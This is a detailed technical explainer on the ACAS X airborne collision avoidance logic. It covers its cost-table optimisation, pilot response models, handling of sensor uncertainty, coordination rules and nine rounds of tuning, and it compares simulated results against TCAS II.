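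In the last five seconds the system never issues a first alert, even if the aircraft are at the same altitude. The model assumes that the pilot takes exactly five seconds to react, so an alert that late would add a cost of 0.01 and change nothing. A milder form of this occurs in the toy case with c = 0.3, one step left and h = 0. An alert there halves the probability of a collision, from 0.5 to 0.25, but this lowers the expected cost of a collision by only 0.25, which is less than the alert's cost of 0.3. The absence of late alerts in the real plots depends entirely on the assumption about pilots. If the model allows some chance that pilots react sooner, the alert region extends towards the moment of closest approach.

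The plot for two level aircraft also has a notch. When they are nearly at the same altitude and plenty of time remains, the system stays silent, although it would alert if they were somewhat further apart in altitude. The toy case explains part of this. With c = 0.3 and three steps left at h = 0, the expected cost is 0.3063 for staying silent and 0.3156 for alerting. If the system waits, the aircraft drift apart half of the time, and it then never alerts. Waiting raises the probability of collision from 0.016 to 0.156, but it still has the lower expected cost because c is so high.

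The toy case cannot produce the notch, because its alert region narrows to h = 0 at longer times instead of opening there. In the toy case, nothing the other aircraft does after the alert can make a climb the wrong choice, whereas in the real model the other aircraft keeps accelerating at random. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an aircraft at the same altitude is about to either climb or descend, with equal probability. If the system orders a climb now, the probability of an NMAC is 6% if the other aircraft also climbs and zero if it descends. Alerting now therefore costs 0.01 + 0.03 = 0.04. If the system waits to see which way the other aircraft moves and then orders the opposite, less time remains and the probability of an NMAC is 1%, so waiting costs 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. When the other aircraft is already well below, a climb is the right choice whatever it does, so waiting is worth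 less.

In 2012 Kochenderfer and colleagues wrote that the notch surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years. TCAS II has no such delay, and a system that commits early to a climb or descent when the aircraft are at equal altitude will sometimes have to reverse its advisory.

The third oddity appears when the equipped aircraft is climbing at 1,500 ft/min towards a level aircraft above it. In some of these states the system orders a climb through the other aircraft's altitude. Suppose the other aircraft is 100 ft above and 11 seconds away. If the system tells the crew to descend, they keep climbing for five seconds and gain 125 ft, then take about six seconds at a quarter of a g to reach a descent of the same rate. They are then 125 ft higher than they started, only 25 ft above the other aircraft. If they keep climbing instead, they pass about 175 ft above it.

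Other slices show what happens after an alert. The one for a crew about to respond to a descend instruction has separate regions for continuing, strengthening, reversing and ending that instruction. The recursion produced all four from the same model and costs, whereas TCAS II needed a separate hand-written rule for the reversal that was missing at Überlingen.

### Pilots who respond late

Assuming that every pilot reacts in exactly five seconds simplifies the calculation, but few pilots do. The 2010 report quotes an analysis of alerts recorded around Boston in 2005 and 2006. Only 13% of pilots responded as TCAS assumes, reacting within five seconds and reaching a vertical speed of 1,500 ft/min. Another 63% moved in the right direction, but later or more gently, and 24% moved the opposite way, some of them probably because they could see the other aircraft.

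Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos replaced the fixed delay with a probability of reacting in each second. After a first alert, a pilot who has not yet reacted does so with probability 1/6 per second, starting with the second in which the alert sounds. The average delay is still five seconds, but one pilot in six reacts at once and about one in six takes ten seconds or longer. After a change of advisory, the probability is 1/4 per second and the average delay is three seconds. The chance of reacting in the next second doesn't depend on how long the pilot has already waited, so the state needs no countdown and only has to record which advisory is showing and which one, if any, the pilot is following.

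Two versions of the pilot model differ in what happens when the advisory changes. In the simpler one, which has 13 advisory states, a pilot who has not yet reacted to the new instruction follows none at all. In the other, which has 49, the pilot keeps following the old instruction with probability 3/4 each second. Suppose a crew are descending at 1,500 ft/min and the system could strengthen the advisory to 2,500 ft/min. In the simpler version, the change will probably make them abandon their current descent, so the best policy never strengthens the advisory in the slice plotted. In the other version, most crews continue to descend while they take in the new instruction, and strengthening becomes worthwhile in part of the plot. The region in which the system reverses the descent also grows, because crews who are slow to reverse go on descending and need more time.

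Small assumptions about crews can therefore change which instructions the system gives. Neither version allows for a pilot responding to a first alert by moving the wrong way, as 24% did around Boston. In flight, the system also has to infer from the aircraft's vertical rate whether a pilot has begun to respond.

### What the grid costs

Altitude and vertical rate vary continuously, but the table stores costs only at a grid of values. For a state between grid points, the system takes a weighted average of the costs at the surrounding points, giving the nearest ones the most weight. This blurs abrupt changes in cost, such as the one between a collision and a miss. If the final cost is 1 at the grid point for 0 ft and 0 at the one for 100 ft, aircraft 50 ft apart get a cost of 0.5, where the true cost is 1.

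A finer grid reduces the error but multiplies the size of the table. The five variables have 21, 21, 21, 41 and 23 values, so the table has 8.7 million states and takes 263 MB. Halving the spacing of the first three would make it almost eight times larger, and adding a sixth variable with 21 values to the original grid would bring it to 183 million states. The 2010 report lists the 11 variables that a complete description of two aircraft moving in three dimensions would need, including range, bearing, ground speeds, heading and turn rates. With 21 values each, they would make 3.5 × 10¹⁴ states, and storing one eight-byte number for each would take 2.8 million gigabytes.

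The researchers avoided this by folding all the horizontal variables into τ. Because every advisory is vertical, they assume that nothing the system does affects the horizontal motion. They can therefore split the problem into two smaller ones. The vertical table gives the expected cost of each action for every possible value of τ, as if τ were known. A second table gives the probability of each value of τ. It uses three horizontal variables, namely the range, the relative speed, and the angle between the direction of relative motion and the line to the other aircraft. If x is the horizontal state, the probability Dₖ(x) that the aircraft first come within 500 ft horizontally after k seconds follows from a similar recursion:

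Dₖ(x) = Σ T(x, x′) · Dₖ₋₁(x′)

The sum runs over all next horizontal states x′. D₀ is 1 if the aircraft are already within 500 ft and 0 otherwise. If they are already that close, all later probabilities are 0. In flight, the system multiplies the vertical cost for each τ by the probability of that τ, sums the products, and adds a term for the chance that the aircraft do not come within 500 ft in the next 40 seconds. The two tables together take about 500 MB, while a single table over all the variables would take more than a terabyte.

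In one simulated encounter, the distance divided by the closing speed gave 21.65 seconds. The table of probabilities gave about a 40% chance that the aircraft would not come within 500 ft of each other in the next 40 seconds, and an average time of 12 seconds if they did. With those probabilities, a descend advisory had an expected cost of 0.00928, compared with 0.00972 for no alert and 0.0113 for a climb, so the system advised a descent. The other aircraft then began to descend faster, and three seconds later the system reversed its advisory to a climb. The aircraft passed 595 ft apart vertically. In the same encounter, TCAS II had alerted 13 seconds earlier with a climb, reversed it to a descent and then strengthened the descent, but the aircraft came within 44 ft vertically and 342 ft horizontally.

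A single encounter chosen by the researchers proves little, but they also ran a million. These compare three ways of estimating τ:

| System | NMACs | Encounters with an alert |
|---|---|---|
| New logic, distance divided by closing speed | 1 | 939,745 |
| New logic, table of probabilities | 2 | 540,113 |
| New logic, 100 simulated paths each second | 11 | 400,457 |
| TCAS II version 7.1 | 101 | 994,640 |

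Using the table of probabilities instead of the single estimate cut alerts by more than 40%, and the difference between one NMAC and two is too small to mean anything. The comparison with TCAS is less informative because the researchers generated the encounters with the same random accelerations they had optimised the new logic for. They also aimed the aircraft at each other, so neither system's alert rate resembles that of ordinary flying.

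This shortcut treats the uncertainty about τ as if it would vanish after the present decision, because the vertical table assumes that τ is known. If anything, this makes waiting look slightly better than it is, since the calculation assumes better information later. The calculation also stops when the aircraft come within 500 ft horizontally. That is reasonable for aircraft that meet head-on, but two aircraft on nearly parallel paths can stay that close for many seconds, and an alert could still help. The method therefore continues the calculation for five more steps after that point. The split would not carry over directly to ACAS Xu, whose horizontal advisories change the motion that the second table takes as given.

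### Why a threshold is not enough

The time limits in TCAS II are based on straight-line projections, so the system has to allow for deviations by requiring several times the vertical separation that defines an NMAC. The 2010 report contrasts this with alerting whenever any conceivable manoeuvre would cause a collision. That is safer but produces far too many alerts, because it treats unlikely manoeuvres like likely ones. Weighting each possible path by its probability avoids both problems.

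In the toy case, a time limit can reproduce the best policy for some values of c but not others. With c = 0.1 and at most two steps to go, the best policy is a time limit that alerts whenever h is between −1 and 1. With c = 0.3, the best policy alerts at h = 0 with two steps left but not with one. No time limit does that, because an encounter inside the limit with two steps left is also inside it with one.

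A natural improvement is to alert when the probability of a collision exceeds a threshold. The 2010 report tests three rules of this kind:

- The conservative rule alerts as soon as the probability of a collision without an alert exceeds the threshold, and picks the advisory that lowers it most. Other researchers had proposed it for parallel approaches.
- The delay rule waits as long as at least one advisory would still bring the probability below the threshold. Lincoln Laboratory had considered it in the late 1980s for TCAS III, a planned successor that never entered service.
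- The conservative delay rule waits only while more than one advisory would do so, and so usually alerts at a time between the other two.

Whatever its threshold, none of the three rules can reproduce the best policy in the toy case with c = 0.3, which at h = 0 alerts with two steps left but not with one. At h = 0 the probability of a collision without an alert is 0.375 with two steps left and 0.5 with one. A conservative rule that alerts at 0.375 must also alert at 0.5, where an alert no longer lowers the expected cost. The other two rules alert at h = 0 only when no advisory can bring the probability below the threshold. An alert leaves a probability of 0.0625 with two steps left and 0.25 with one, so if they alert at two steps they must also alert at one. All three rules compare a probability with a fixed number, whereas the expected-cost rule depends on how much an alert now would improve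 on the best the system could still do later.

The 2010 report gives an example in which the choice of rule affects safety. An alert issued now fails with some probability γ between 0 and 1, an alert issued one step later always works, and a collision is certain without an alert. The expected-cost rule waits one step, then alerts and prevents every collision. The conservative rule alerts at once because a collision is otherwise certain, and the alert fails with probability γ. The delay rule also alerts at once if γ is above its threshold. If γ is below the threshold, the rule waits, then waits again at the next step because an alert there would still work, and the aircraft collide.

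Kochenderfer and colleagues prove in the 2010 report that no policy can have fewer collisions than the expected-cost rule at the same alert rate, or fewer alerts at the same collision rate. The proof assumes that the model is correct and the grid is fine enough, and in their own tests the grid was too coarse. With small random accelerations, the threshold rules, which used probabilities estimated from simulated paths and needed no grid, could prevent every simulated collision if they alerted often enough. The expected-cost policy never got below a collision rate of 0.6%. On this simple problem, a good probability threshold did about as well as the expected-cost policy, and sometimes better.

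The stronger reasons for the expected-cost approach are practical. Designers can assign separate costs to reversals and strengthenings, and the same calculation accounts for them. Almost all the computation also happens on the ground, before flight. In the 2011 version, looking up the costs in flight took less than a millisecond, while the threshold rules had to simulate about 100 paths every second.

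The proof's other condition is harder to meet, because real pilots do not accelerate at random. To see how much this matters, Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos optimised their logic for one level of random acceleration and tested it at levels from zero to almost twice as high. Performance fell off gradually, and the logic still did better than TCAS overall. They also tried encounters from a statistical model fitted to nine months of US radar data, which differs in structure from the one behind the logic. For these tests they used an earlier version with only the simple estimate of τ, and they added a variant that takes, for each action, the worst expected cost under three levels of acceleration:

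| Logic | Price of an alert | Encounters with an NMAC | Encounters with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS II version 7.1 | – | 1.13% | 92.9% |
| Optimised for one level | 0.01 | 0.09% | 93.2% |
| Worst of three levels | 0.01 | 0.03% | 96.3% |
| Worst of three levels | 0.1 | 0.29% | 83.1% |

Planning for the worst case reduced NMACs by two thirds but added alerts. Raising the penalty for an alert tenfold removed more alerts than that planning had added, but led to about ten times as many NMACs. TCAS alerted in 93% of these encounters but in only 51% of those in the 2010 test, so the two samples must differ substantially, and neither percentage is an estimate of how often crews would hear an alert in service.

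## Alerting when the aircraft's position is uncertain

The cost table has an entry for every altitude and vertical rate on its grid, but in flight the system has only measurements, some of them poor. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos modelled the TCAS sensor with a typical error of 50 ft in range and 10° in bearing. The range error hardly matters, but at six nautical miles a 10° bearing error puts the other aircraft about one nautical mile to the side of its true position, more than ten times the 500 ft that defines an NMAC.

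Altitude reports are more accurate but arrive in steps. According to *Airborne Collision Avoidance in Mixed Equipage Environments* (Asmar, 2013), newer Mode S transponders generally report in steps of 25 ft and older Mode C ones in steps of 100 ft. With 100 ft steps, when an aircraft climbs steadily at 500 ft/min, its reported altitude stays the same for 12 seconds and then jumps by 100 ft. A tracker that used these reports directly would show level flight interrupted by a one-second climb at 6,000 ft/min.

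TCAS II reduces its measurements to a single best estimate and uses hand-written rules to determine how reliable it is. ACAS X keeps a set of weighted estimates, called a belief state, and bases its choice on all of them.

### From measurements to a belief state

Every second, the tracker first moves each guess forward according to the model of how aircraft fly. It then reweights each one by how probable the new measurement would be if that guess were true:

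b′(s′) ∝ O(s′, o) · Σ T(s, a, s′) · b(s)

Here b(s) is the old weight of state s, T is the same transition probability as in the cost calculation, and O(s′, o) is the probability of measuring o if the true state is s′. The ∝ means the new weights are rescaled to add up to 1.

In the toy case, suppose h was certainly 1 a moment ago and the system gave no alert. Then h is now 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Suppose an altitude sensor now reads 0, and that the probability of this reading is 0.6 if h is 0, 0.15 if h is 1 and 0.1 if h is 2. Multiplying the two probabilities for each value of h gives 0.15, 0.075 and 0.025. Dividing these by their sum, 0.25, gives an updated belief of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

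The real tracker uses Kalman filters to represent the uncertainty as a bell curve, then draws a few representative samples from it. The 2011 version sampled the horizontal motion, but to save computing time it kept a single best value for the other aircraft's altitude and vertical rate. By 2013 the samples covered those quantities too, and a new vertical tracker allowed for the rounding of altitude reports (Asmar and Kochenderfer, *Optimized Airborne Collision Avoidance in Mixed Equipage Environments*, 2013).

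The belief state also covers whether the crew are following an advisory. Immediately after a first descend advisory, the system uses the pilot model to give a weight of 1/6 to "responding" and 5/6 to "not yet". It then adjusts the weights as the aircraft's vertical rate changes. In one simulated encounter, the weight on "responding" reached 0.9 ten seconds after the pilot began to follow a strengthened advisory. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos warn that the filter may become unstable if pilots do things the model does not account for, and the model leaves out crews who manoeuvre the wrong way.

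### Averaging the costs

To choose an advisory, the system looks up the cost of each action in every sampled state, averages the costs using the weights, and takes the action with the lowest average:

π(b) = argminₐ Σ b(s) · J(s, a)

J(s, a) is the table's expected cost of action a in state s, and argminₐ denotes the action that makes the sum smallest. The method is called QMDP.

Take the belief of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on h = 0, 1 and 2, with two steps left and c = 0.3. The most likely state is h = 0, where a climb costs 0.3625 and silence 0.375, so a system that acted on its best guess would alert. Averaging gives a different answer:

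| Belief | Silence | Climb | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| h = 0 for certain | 0.375 | 0.3625 | Alert |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 on h = 0, 1, 2 | 0.306 | 0.338 | Silence |
| 0.9, 0.1 on h = 0, 1 | 0.3625 | 0.356 | Alert |

The alert lowers the cost by only 0.0125 if h is 0 but raises it by 0.05 if h is 1 and by more if h is 2. Alerting therefore has the lower average cost only when h is very likely to be 0.

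Averaging over the belief can also trigger an alert that acting on the best guess would miss. Suppose c = 0.1, one step is left, and the belief is 0.55 on h = 2 and 0.45 on h = 0. The best guess is h = 2, where the aircraft are safely apart and silence has zero cost. Averaged over both positions, silence has an expected cost of 0.225 and a climb has an expected cost of 0.2125, so the system alerts.

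### What the average leaves out

QMDP accounts for current uncertainty about the state, but the table's costs are calculated as if the system will know the state exactly from the next decision onward. Like the shortcut for τ, this makes waiting look better than it is.

Suppose h is certainly 0 with three steps left, c is 0.296, and the altitude reports are about to stop. QMDP assigns silence a cost of 0.3043 because it assumes the system will learn at the next step whether h is still 0 and alert only if it is. Alerting now costs 0.3116, so QMDP waits. Without further reports, however, the best the system could do after waiting is to stay silent to the end, which leads to a collision with probability 0.3125. Alerting now would therefore have a slightly lower expected cost than waiting.

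For the same reason, QMDP gives no credit to an action for improving the information. A doctor who reasoned this way would never order a test before operating, because they would assume that the diagnosis would be clear by the next decision anyway. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos acknowledge that QMDP tends to fail on problems that require gathering information, but they expect it to work well for collision avoidance because a climb or a descent reveals little more about the other aircraft than giving no alert does.

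The alternative is to plan over belief states directly, as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The solution would have to give an action for every possible set of weights over millions of states. *Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance using Continuous-State POMDPs*, by Bai, Hsu and colleagues, proposes a method that avoids a grid of states, because existing algorithms that rely on one cannot handle so many dimensions.

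Because the table is separate from the sensors, giving an aircraft a better sensor requires changing only the tracker. TCAS II is less flexible. According to Kochenderfer and colleagues, some TCAS II units use the satellite positions that aircraft broadcast to help with tracking, but these units go back to transponder measurements alone well before issuing an advisory.

### How much sensor noise matters

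Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos tested the 2011 logic with perfect sensors and with the noisy TCAS sensor, on encounters from the model fitted to US radar data. In these tests, every pilot responded after the standard delay.

| System | NMACs per million encounters, perfect sensor | With noise | Encounters with an alert, perfect sensor | With noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New logic, table of probabilities for τ | 61 | 70 | 11.6% | 20.1% |
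| New logic, distance divided by closing speed | 37 | 34 | 40.2% | 39.2% |
| TCAS II | 154 | 143 | 46.6% | 50.3% |

With noise, the version that uses the table of probabilities had half as many NMACs as TCAS II and alerted less than half as often. Noise barely affected its safety but nearly doubled its alert rate. This version also strengthened its advisories in 11% of encounters, compared with 1% for TCAS II.

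The test compares whole systems, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from using weighted samples instead of a best guess. Katz and colleagues, however, credit the use of uncertainty information with improving ACAS X's performance.

The results were worse in a second set of encounters, many of them head-on, generated with random accelerations. Noise raised the same version's NMACs from 1 to 29 per million, and those of TCAS II from 61 to 75. An error in bearing can make an aircraft that is coming straight ahead appear to be passing to one side, so the system does not alert. TCAS II is less sensitive to such errors because it uses bearing only to cancel alerts when the projected miss distance is large.

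The sensor model has no lasting bias, but Katz and colleagues note that real bearing errors are correlated over time. A filter that treats each error as independent will become too confident, because an error that persists for several seconds does not average out.

### Penalties added in flight

The table cannot express everything the designers want. A rule that refers to height above the ground, or to how long ago an advisory ended, would need another state variable and a much larger table. ACAS X handles such rules with online costs, which it adds to the table's values in flight before choosing the cheapest action. Asmar and Kochenderfer list those in the 2013 development version, including these:

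| Situation | Penalised action | Online cost |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 1,000 ft | Any advisory | Infinite |
| Below about 1,100 ft | Descending at 1,500 ft/min or more | Infinite |
| Below about 1,550 ft | Descending at 2,500 ft/min or more | Infinite |
| First 3 s of tracking an aircraft | Any advisory | Infinite |
| Within 10 s of issuing an advisory | Reversing or ending it | 0.05 |
| Within 10 s of issuing an advisory | Any other change | 0.025 |
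| Within 10 s of ending an advisory | Issuing a new one | 0.05 |

Each altitude limit has two thresholds. Advisories stop when a descending aircraft passes 900 ft and resume only when a climbing one passes 1,100 ft, so that they do not switch on and off repeatedly near the boundary. An inhibit of this kind was also in effect during the 2025 collision over the Potomac.

An infinite cost prohibits an action, like an if-then rule in TCAS II, while a finite cost only discourages it. In this version, the table set a cost of 0.0025 for a first alert and 0.008 for a reversal. With the additional 0.05, a reversal in the first ten seconds has to lower the probability of an NMAC by nearly six percentage points to be worthwhile. TCAS II version 7.1 forbids its post-Überlingen reversal during the same ten seconds.

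The optimisation does not include the online costs. Near the ground, for example, the table may favour waiting because a descent would still be available a few seconds later, even though the inhibit will have ruled it out by then. The guarantee that no other policy does better in the model therefore applies only to the table, and the designers have to check the table and the online costs together by simulation.

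### When both aircraft carry the system

Two aircraft at the same altitude using the same table would choose the same direction. Because each aircraft has its own noisy measurements, each could also conclude that it is the higher one.

In theory, the best solution is to compute a joint plan that gives the best pair of advisories for every situation. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos compared this with simpler schemes in 500,000 simulated encounters:

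| Scheme | NMACs per million, perfect sensors | With noise | Encounters with an alert, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint plan, each aircraft uses its own measurements | 7.7 | 165 | 30% |
| Separate plans, no messages | 7.0 | 30 | 41% |
| Joint plan, one aircraft chooses for both | – | 15 | 31% |
| Separate plans, the second aircraft must choose a compatible direction | 2.7 | 6.8 | 41% |
| TCAS II | 12 | 14 | 51% |

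The alert rates are for the first aircraft in each pair. The joint plan beat TCAS II when the sensors were perfect, but with noise it had about 12 times as many NMACs. Each aircraft relied on the other to do its half of a plan that the other might not have chosen. The separate plans assume that the other aircraft will not help, so they alert more often but are more robust.

ACAS X adopted the last of the new schemes, which also lets it work with the many aircraft that will keep TCAS II for years. It uses the same messages and tie-break as TCAS II, so the aircraft with the lower transponder address leads. When the follower receives "do not climb", it adds an infinite online cost to every upward advisory.

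Asmar and Kochenderfer found that this rule was not enough by itself, and they added others:

| Coordination rules (2013 version) | Risk ratio |
|---|---|
| None | 0.049 |
| Follower must choose a compatible direction | 0.011 |
| Leader must also do so if the follower alerted first | 0.0059 |
| All online costs, including a limit on reversals | 0.0033 |
| TCAS II | 0.0088 |

With only the basic rule, ACAS X was less safe than TCAS II, though it alerted in 28% of encounters, compared with 53% for TCAS II. The hand-written additions cut its risk ratio by more than two thirds without changing the table or the alert rate.

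The limit on reversals compensates for the table's assumption that the other aircraft never follows an advisory of its own. In one simulated encounter, the follower had begun to level off as instructed, but the leader's tracker had not yet detected this. The leader reversed its advisory twice, and the aircraft passed 35 ft apart vertically. The added rule bans the leader from reversing for ten seconds after a conflicting message if the aircraft are within 200 ft of each other vertically. With this rule, the aircraft passed 385 ft apart.

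The ban increases the risk of collision when the other crew do not comply, as at Überlingen. Asmar and Kochenderfer write that the full set of rules did best in every scenario, but in their figures for a follower's crew who ignored their advisories, the risk ratio was 0.029 with the ban and 0.025 without it. TCAS II did worse than both, at 0.051.

They also paired one aircraft carrying ACAS X with one carrying TCAS II. The risk ratio was 0.0029 or 0.0037, depending on which aircraft was the leader, so equipping one aircraft with ACAS X provides most of the safety gain. It doesn't provide most of the reduction in alerts, because the TCAS II aircraft still alerts as before, and 53% of these mixed encounters produced an alert.

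### Several aircraft at once

Each additional intruder would add at least three variables to the state, so a table for several aircraft is out of the question. ACAS X instead looks up the costs for each intruder as if it were the only one, adds the online costs, and then combines the results. Asmar and Kochenderfer illustrate two ways of doing so with invented costs:

| | No alert | Climb | Descend |
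|---|---|---|---|
| First intruder | 13 | 11 | 7 |
| Second intruder | 15 | 0 | 8 |
| Sum | 28 | 11 | 15 |
| Worst case | 15 | 11 | 8 |

Adding the two intruders' costs for each action favours a climb, which is ideal for avoiding the second intruder but bad for avoiding the first. Taking the higher of the two costs favours a descent, which is tolerable for both. Adding also counts the cost of the same alert twice, which delays the alert. ACAS X takes the higher cost, although the two methods produced similar results in simulation. With two intruders that had no collision avoidance system, the risk ratio was 0.104 when taking the higher cost and 0.103 when adding, compared with 0.130 for TCAS II. Both methods alerted in 46% of encounters, and TCAS II alerted in 64%.

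The designers needed hand-written rules here too. A distant aircraft that poses no threat would still influence the combined costs, so ACAS X counts an intruder only if it would trigger an alert by itself. When one aircraft is above and another below, the best advisory may be to level off between them. The table has no such action, so the system builds its cost from the costs of other advisories and subtracts a small bonus. If an intruder without a collision avoidance system is already within 150 ft vertically, levelling off could mean flying into it, so an online cost forbids the advisory in that case. In one set of simulations with two such intruders, this prohibition lowered the risk ratio from 0.072 to 0.041.

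ACAS X had its weakest results in encounters where two aircraft carried it and a third carried no system. Its overall risk ratio was slightly better than that of TCAS II (0.106 compared with 0.117). But in every million encounters, ACAS X caused 311 NMACs that would not have happened without it, compared with 217 for TCAS II. Many of the NMACs ACAS X caused occurred when one equipped aircraft manoeuvred towards the third to avoid the other. A crew between two intruders may also need more warning than usual, but the combined costs never trigger an alert earlier than one of the intruders would by itself. Asmar and Kochenderfer suggest adding another hand-written rule, a bonus for alerting once several intruders come close enough.

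## Tuning the costs against alert rates and pilot acceptance

Dynamic programming finds the best logic for a given set of costs, but people have to choose the costs, and the 2011 values were little more than guesses. According to Holland and colleagues, a team at Lincoln Laboratory revised the logic nine times in fifteen months to have a version ready for the first flight test in August 2013.

In each round, the team set the costs and a computer calculated a new logic table from them. They then simulated ACAS X and TCAS in the same encounters and listed where the new logic was acceptable and where it was deficient. They described the behaviours they wanted instead, ranked them by priority, and passed the list to the people who tuned the logic. The tuners worked out which costs governed each behaviour, then changed those costs or added new ones for the next round. ACAS X had to do at least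 as well as TCAS on every measure.

A round took about seven weeks on average, compared with six years for version 7.1 of TCAS II, but ACAS X still had to be validated and standardised.

### Three families of measures

The team grouped its measures into safety, operational suitability and pilot acceptability.

The team measured safety by the risk ratio. They also divided the remaining NMACs into unresolved ones, which happen with or without the system, and induced ones, which happen only because the system intervened. They gave more attention to induced NMACs.

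Operational suitability concerns how much the alerts disturb normal traffic. The main measure is how often the system alerts in encounters that were not dangerous. Another is the rate of disruptive alerts. How disruptive an alert is depends on how much the crew must change what the aircraft is already doing. A crew descending at 1,000 ft/min must change their vertical speed by 1,000 ft/min if told to level off, but by 2,500 ft/min if told to climb at 1,500 ft/min. The team broke these rates down by procedure, altitude, airspace, airport and type of operator, because a good average can hide a bad result at one airport.

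Pilot acceptability covers whether alerts match what crews expect. Reversals should be rare because they surprise and confuse crews. Advisories to cross the other aircraft's altitude should also be rare, because pilots are reluctant to climb towards an aircraft above them. But when two aircraft are closing fast in altitude, a crossing can be the safest choice, even if it contradicts the controller's clearance. The team also looked at the timing, length and sequence of alerts, and had pilots fly different versions of the logic in a cockpit simulator.

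### Modelled and recorded encounters

Real NMACs are too rare to give a reliable risk ratio, so the team generated millions of encounters from a statistical model that researchers at Lincoln Laboratory had built from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. As Katz and colleagues explain, building such a model starts with finding occasions when two aircraft came close and extracting variables such as altitude and speed. The researchers then fit two Bayesian networks, sets of linked probability tables that record how the variables depend on each other. For example, aircraft at higher altitudes tend to fly faster. One network gives the probability of each starting situation, and the other gives that of each change from one moment to the next.

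The computer produces an encounter by sampling a starting situation and moving both aircraft forward step by step. It generates the two tracks together because a controller talking to both crews often directs one aircraft with the other in mind. The logic table is instead based on an assumption of random accelerations, so simulations with the encounter model also partly test that assumption.

Modelled encounters are less useful for predicting how often crews would hear an alert in everyday traffic, so the team used recorded encounters from the FAA programme whose data Olszta and Olson had analysed. By 2013 the programme's TCAS Resolution Advisory Monitoring System (TRAMS) had collected more than 100,000 encounters in 21 busy terminal areas. The team simulated both ACAS X and TCAS in these encounters. TCAS had alerted in all of them, so the simulations cannot show how often ACAS X would alert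 where TCAS does not.

The recorded tracks raise another difficulty, which Holland and colleagues do not discuss. A crew who received the original alert may have responded to it, so the radar recorded an encounter that was already partly resolved. In a replay, TCAS alerts at about the same moment as it did in flight, before any response. ACAS X usually alerts later, when the recorded aircraft may already be moving out of the way. Unless the team removed these responses from the tracks, some of the reduction in alerts is an artefact.

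The team used smaller models for particular procedures, such as aircraft passing 500 ft or 1,000 ft apart. One model covered a procedure planned for the future, in which aircraft en route fly only three nautical miles apart. The team also inspected hundreds of encounters by hand over the nine rounds. When they found the logic doing something undesirable, they described the behaviour in general terms and had a computer search all the encounters for it.

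### What the first versions got wrong

The first version produced nearly five times as many reversals as TCAS. In one encounter it reversed its advisory ten times in 21 seconds. The crew would have heard a rapid string of contradictory instructions that did not resolve the encounter.

The team considered a reversal justified only if the other aircraft had manoeuvred after the first alert and created a new danger. Otherwise the first alert had been the wrong one, because the simulated pilot always responded in the standard way. The team raised the cost of a reversal and put an infinite cost on any further reversal in the same encounter. By the last round, ACAS X reversed about a third as often as TCAS.

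The first version also issued 54% more altitude crossings than TCAS, and it reversed many of them when crossing no longer looked best. Holland and colleagues do not name the costs that fixed this, and say only that they adjusted the logic to encourage crossings where the two aircraft were closing quickly in altitude. The last version had 53% fewer crossings than TCAS. In nearly 40% of the encounters where TCAS advised a crossing, ACAS X did not alert, and in many of those encounters the aircraft were going to pass at a safe horizontal distance anyway.

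Disruptive alerts took longer to reduce. The first three versions alerted less often than TCAS but issued more climbs and descents. A flat cost per alert has this effect because it penalizes a climb no more than a level-off, and the climb usually gives more separation. The team increased the general cost of an alert and added a cost that grows with the difference between the advised and current vertical speeds. Over the next six rounds, level-offs and "Monitor vertical speed" replaced many of the climbs and descents.

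Holland and colleagues illustrate the result with an encounter in which a descending aircraft meets a light aircraft that climbs and then levels off 500 ft away. TCAS first commands a descent through the other aircraft's altitude, then reverses to a climb, and then weakens the climb to a level-off. ACAS X alerts a little later and issues only "Level off", which is what the crew intended to do.

### Results after nine rounds

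The paper's summary table and its text disagree on several figures for the final version. All of them are changes relative to TCAS in simulation, with the same transponder measurements for both systems:

| Measure | Summary table | Text, where it differs |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio | −59% | |
| Induced NMACs | −50% | |
| Unresolved NMACs | −66% | |
| All alerts | −59% | −50% |
| All alerts, aircraft 500 ft apart | −67% | |
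| All alerts, level-offs 1,000 ft apart | −71% | −55% |
| Climbs and descents | −28% | |
| Climbs and descents, 500 ft apart | −58% | |
| Climbs and descents, level-offs 1,000 ft apart | −55% | −76% |
| Reversals | −65% | −68% |
| Altitude crossings | −53% | |
| Complex alert sequences | −98% | |
| Strengthened advisories | +6% | |

For all alerts, 59% is the more likely figure, because the table also gives reductions of 62% for major airlines, 64% for regional airlines and 52% for business jets, which cannot average as low as 50%. For the 1,000 ft level-offs, 55% appears in both places but refers to different things, so one of the two probably has its labels swapped.

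The risk ratio was 0.036 for TCAS and 0.0148 for ACAS X. For every 1,000 NMACs that would occur without any system, about 36 occur with TCAS and about 15 with ACAS X. ACAS X itself induces more than half of the NMACs that occur with it. For TCAS, the paper's induced and unresolved parts (0.0162 and 0.0190) do not add up to the total. An unresolved part of 0.0198 would fit both the total and the stated improvement, so 0.0190 is probably a misprint.

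Much of the reduction in alerts comes from mild advisories. For two level aircraft 500 ft apart vertically, ACAS X omits the "Monitor vertical speed" advisory that TCAS announces about 26 seconds before they pass. Commands to climb or descend fell by only 28%, so an ACAS X alert is between 1.4 and 1.8 times as likely as a TCAS alert to be one of these commands, depending on which figure for the overall reduction is right.

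The 28% reduction is also hard to reconcile with the much larger reductions for 500 ft and 1,000 ft separations unless ACAS X did less well in other encounters. If half of TCAS's climbs and descents came from those procedures, the number in all other encounters did not fall.

Alerts fell in every terminal area, by between 43% in Saint Louis and 67% in Portland. In more than 27,000 encounters around New York, they fell by 60%, and ACAS X created no new places with frequent alerts. The reduction was 82% above 18,000 ft but only 25% in the airspace around smaller airports with a control tower.

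Strengthened advisories increased because ACAS X starts with the mildest advisory that should be safe and issues a stronger one if the separation keeps shrinking. TCAS often starts with a climb or descent advisory and then weakens it, which it did more than 9,200 times in these simulations, compared with 14 for ACAS X. Starting with a mild advisory spares most crews an unnecessary manoeuvre, but the few who need the stronger one hear it later and have to respond to a second instruction, which the simulated crews always did.

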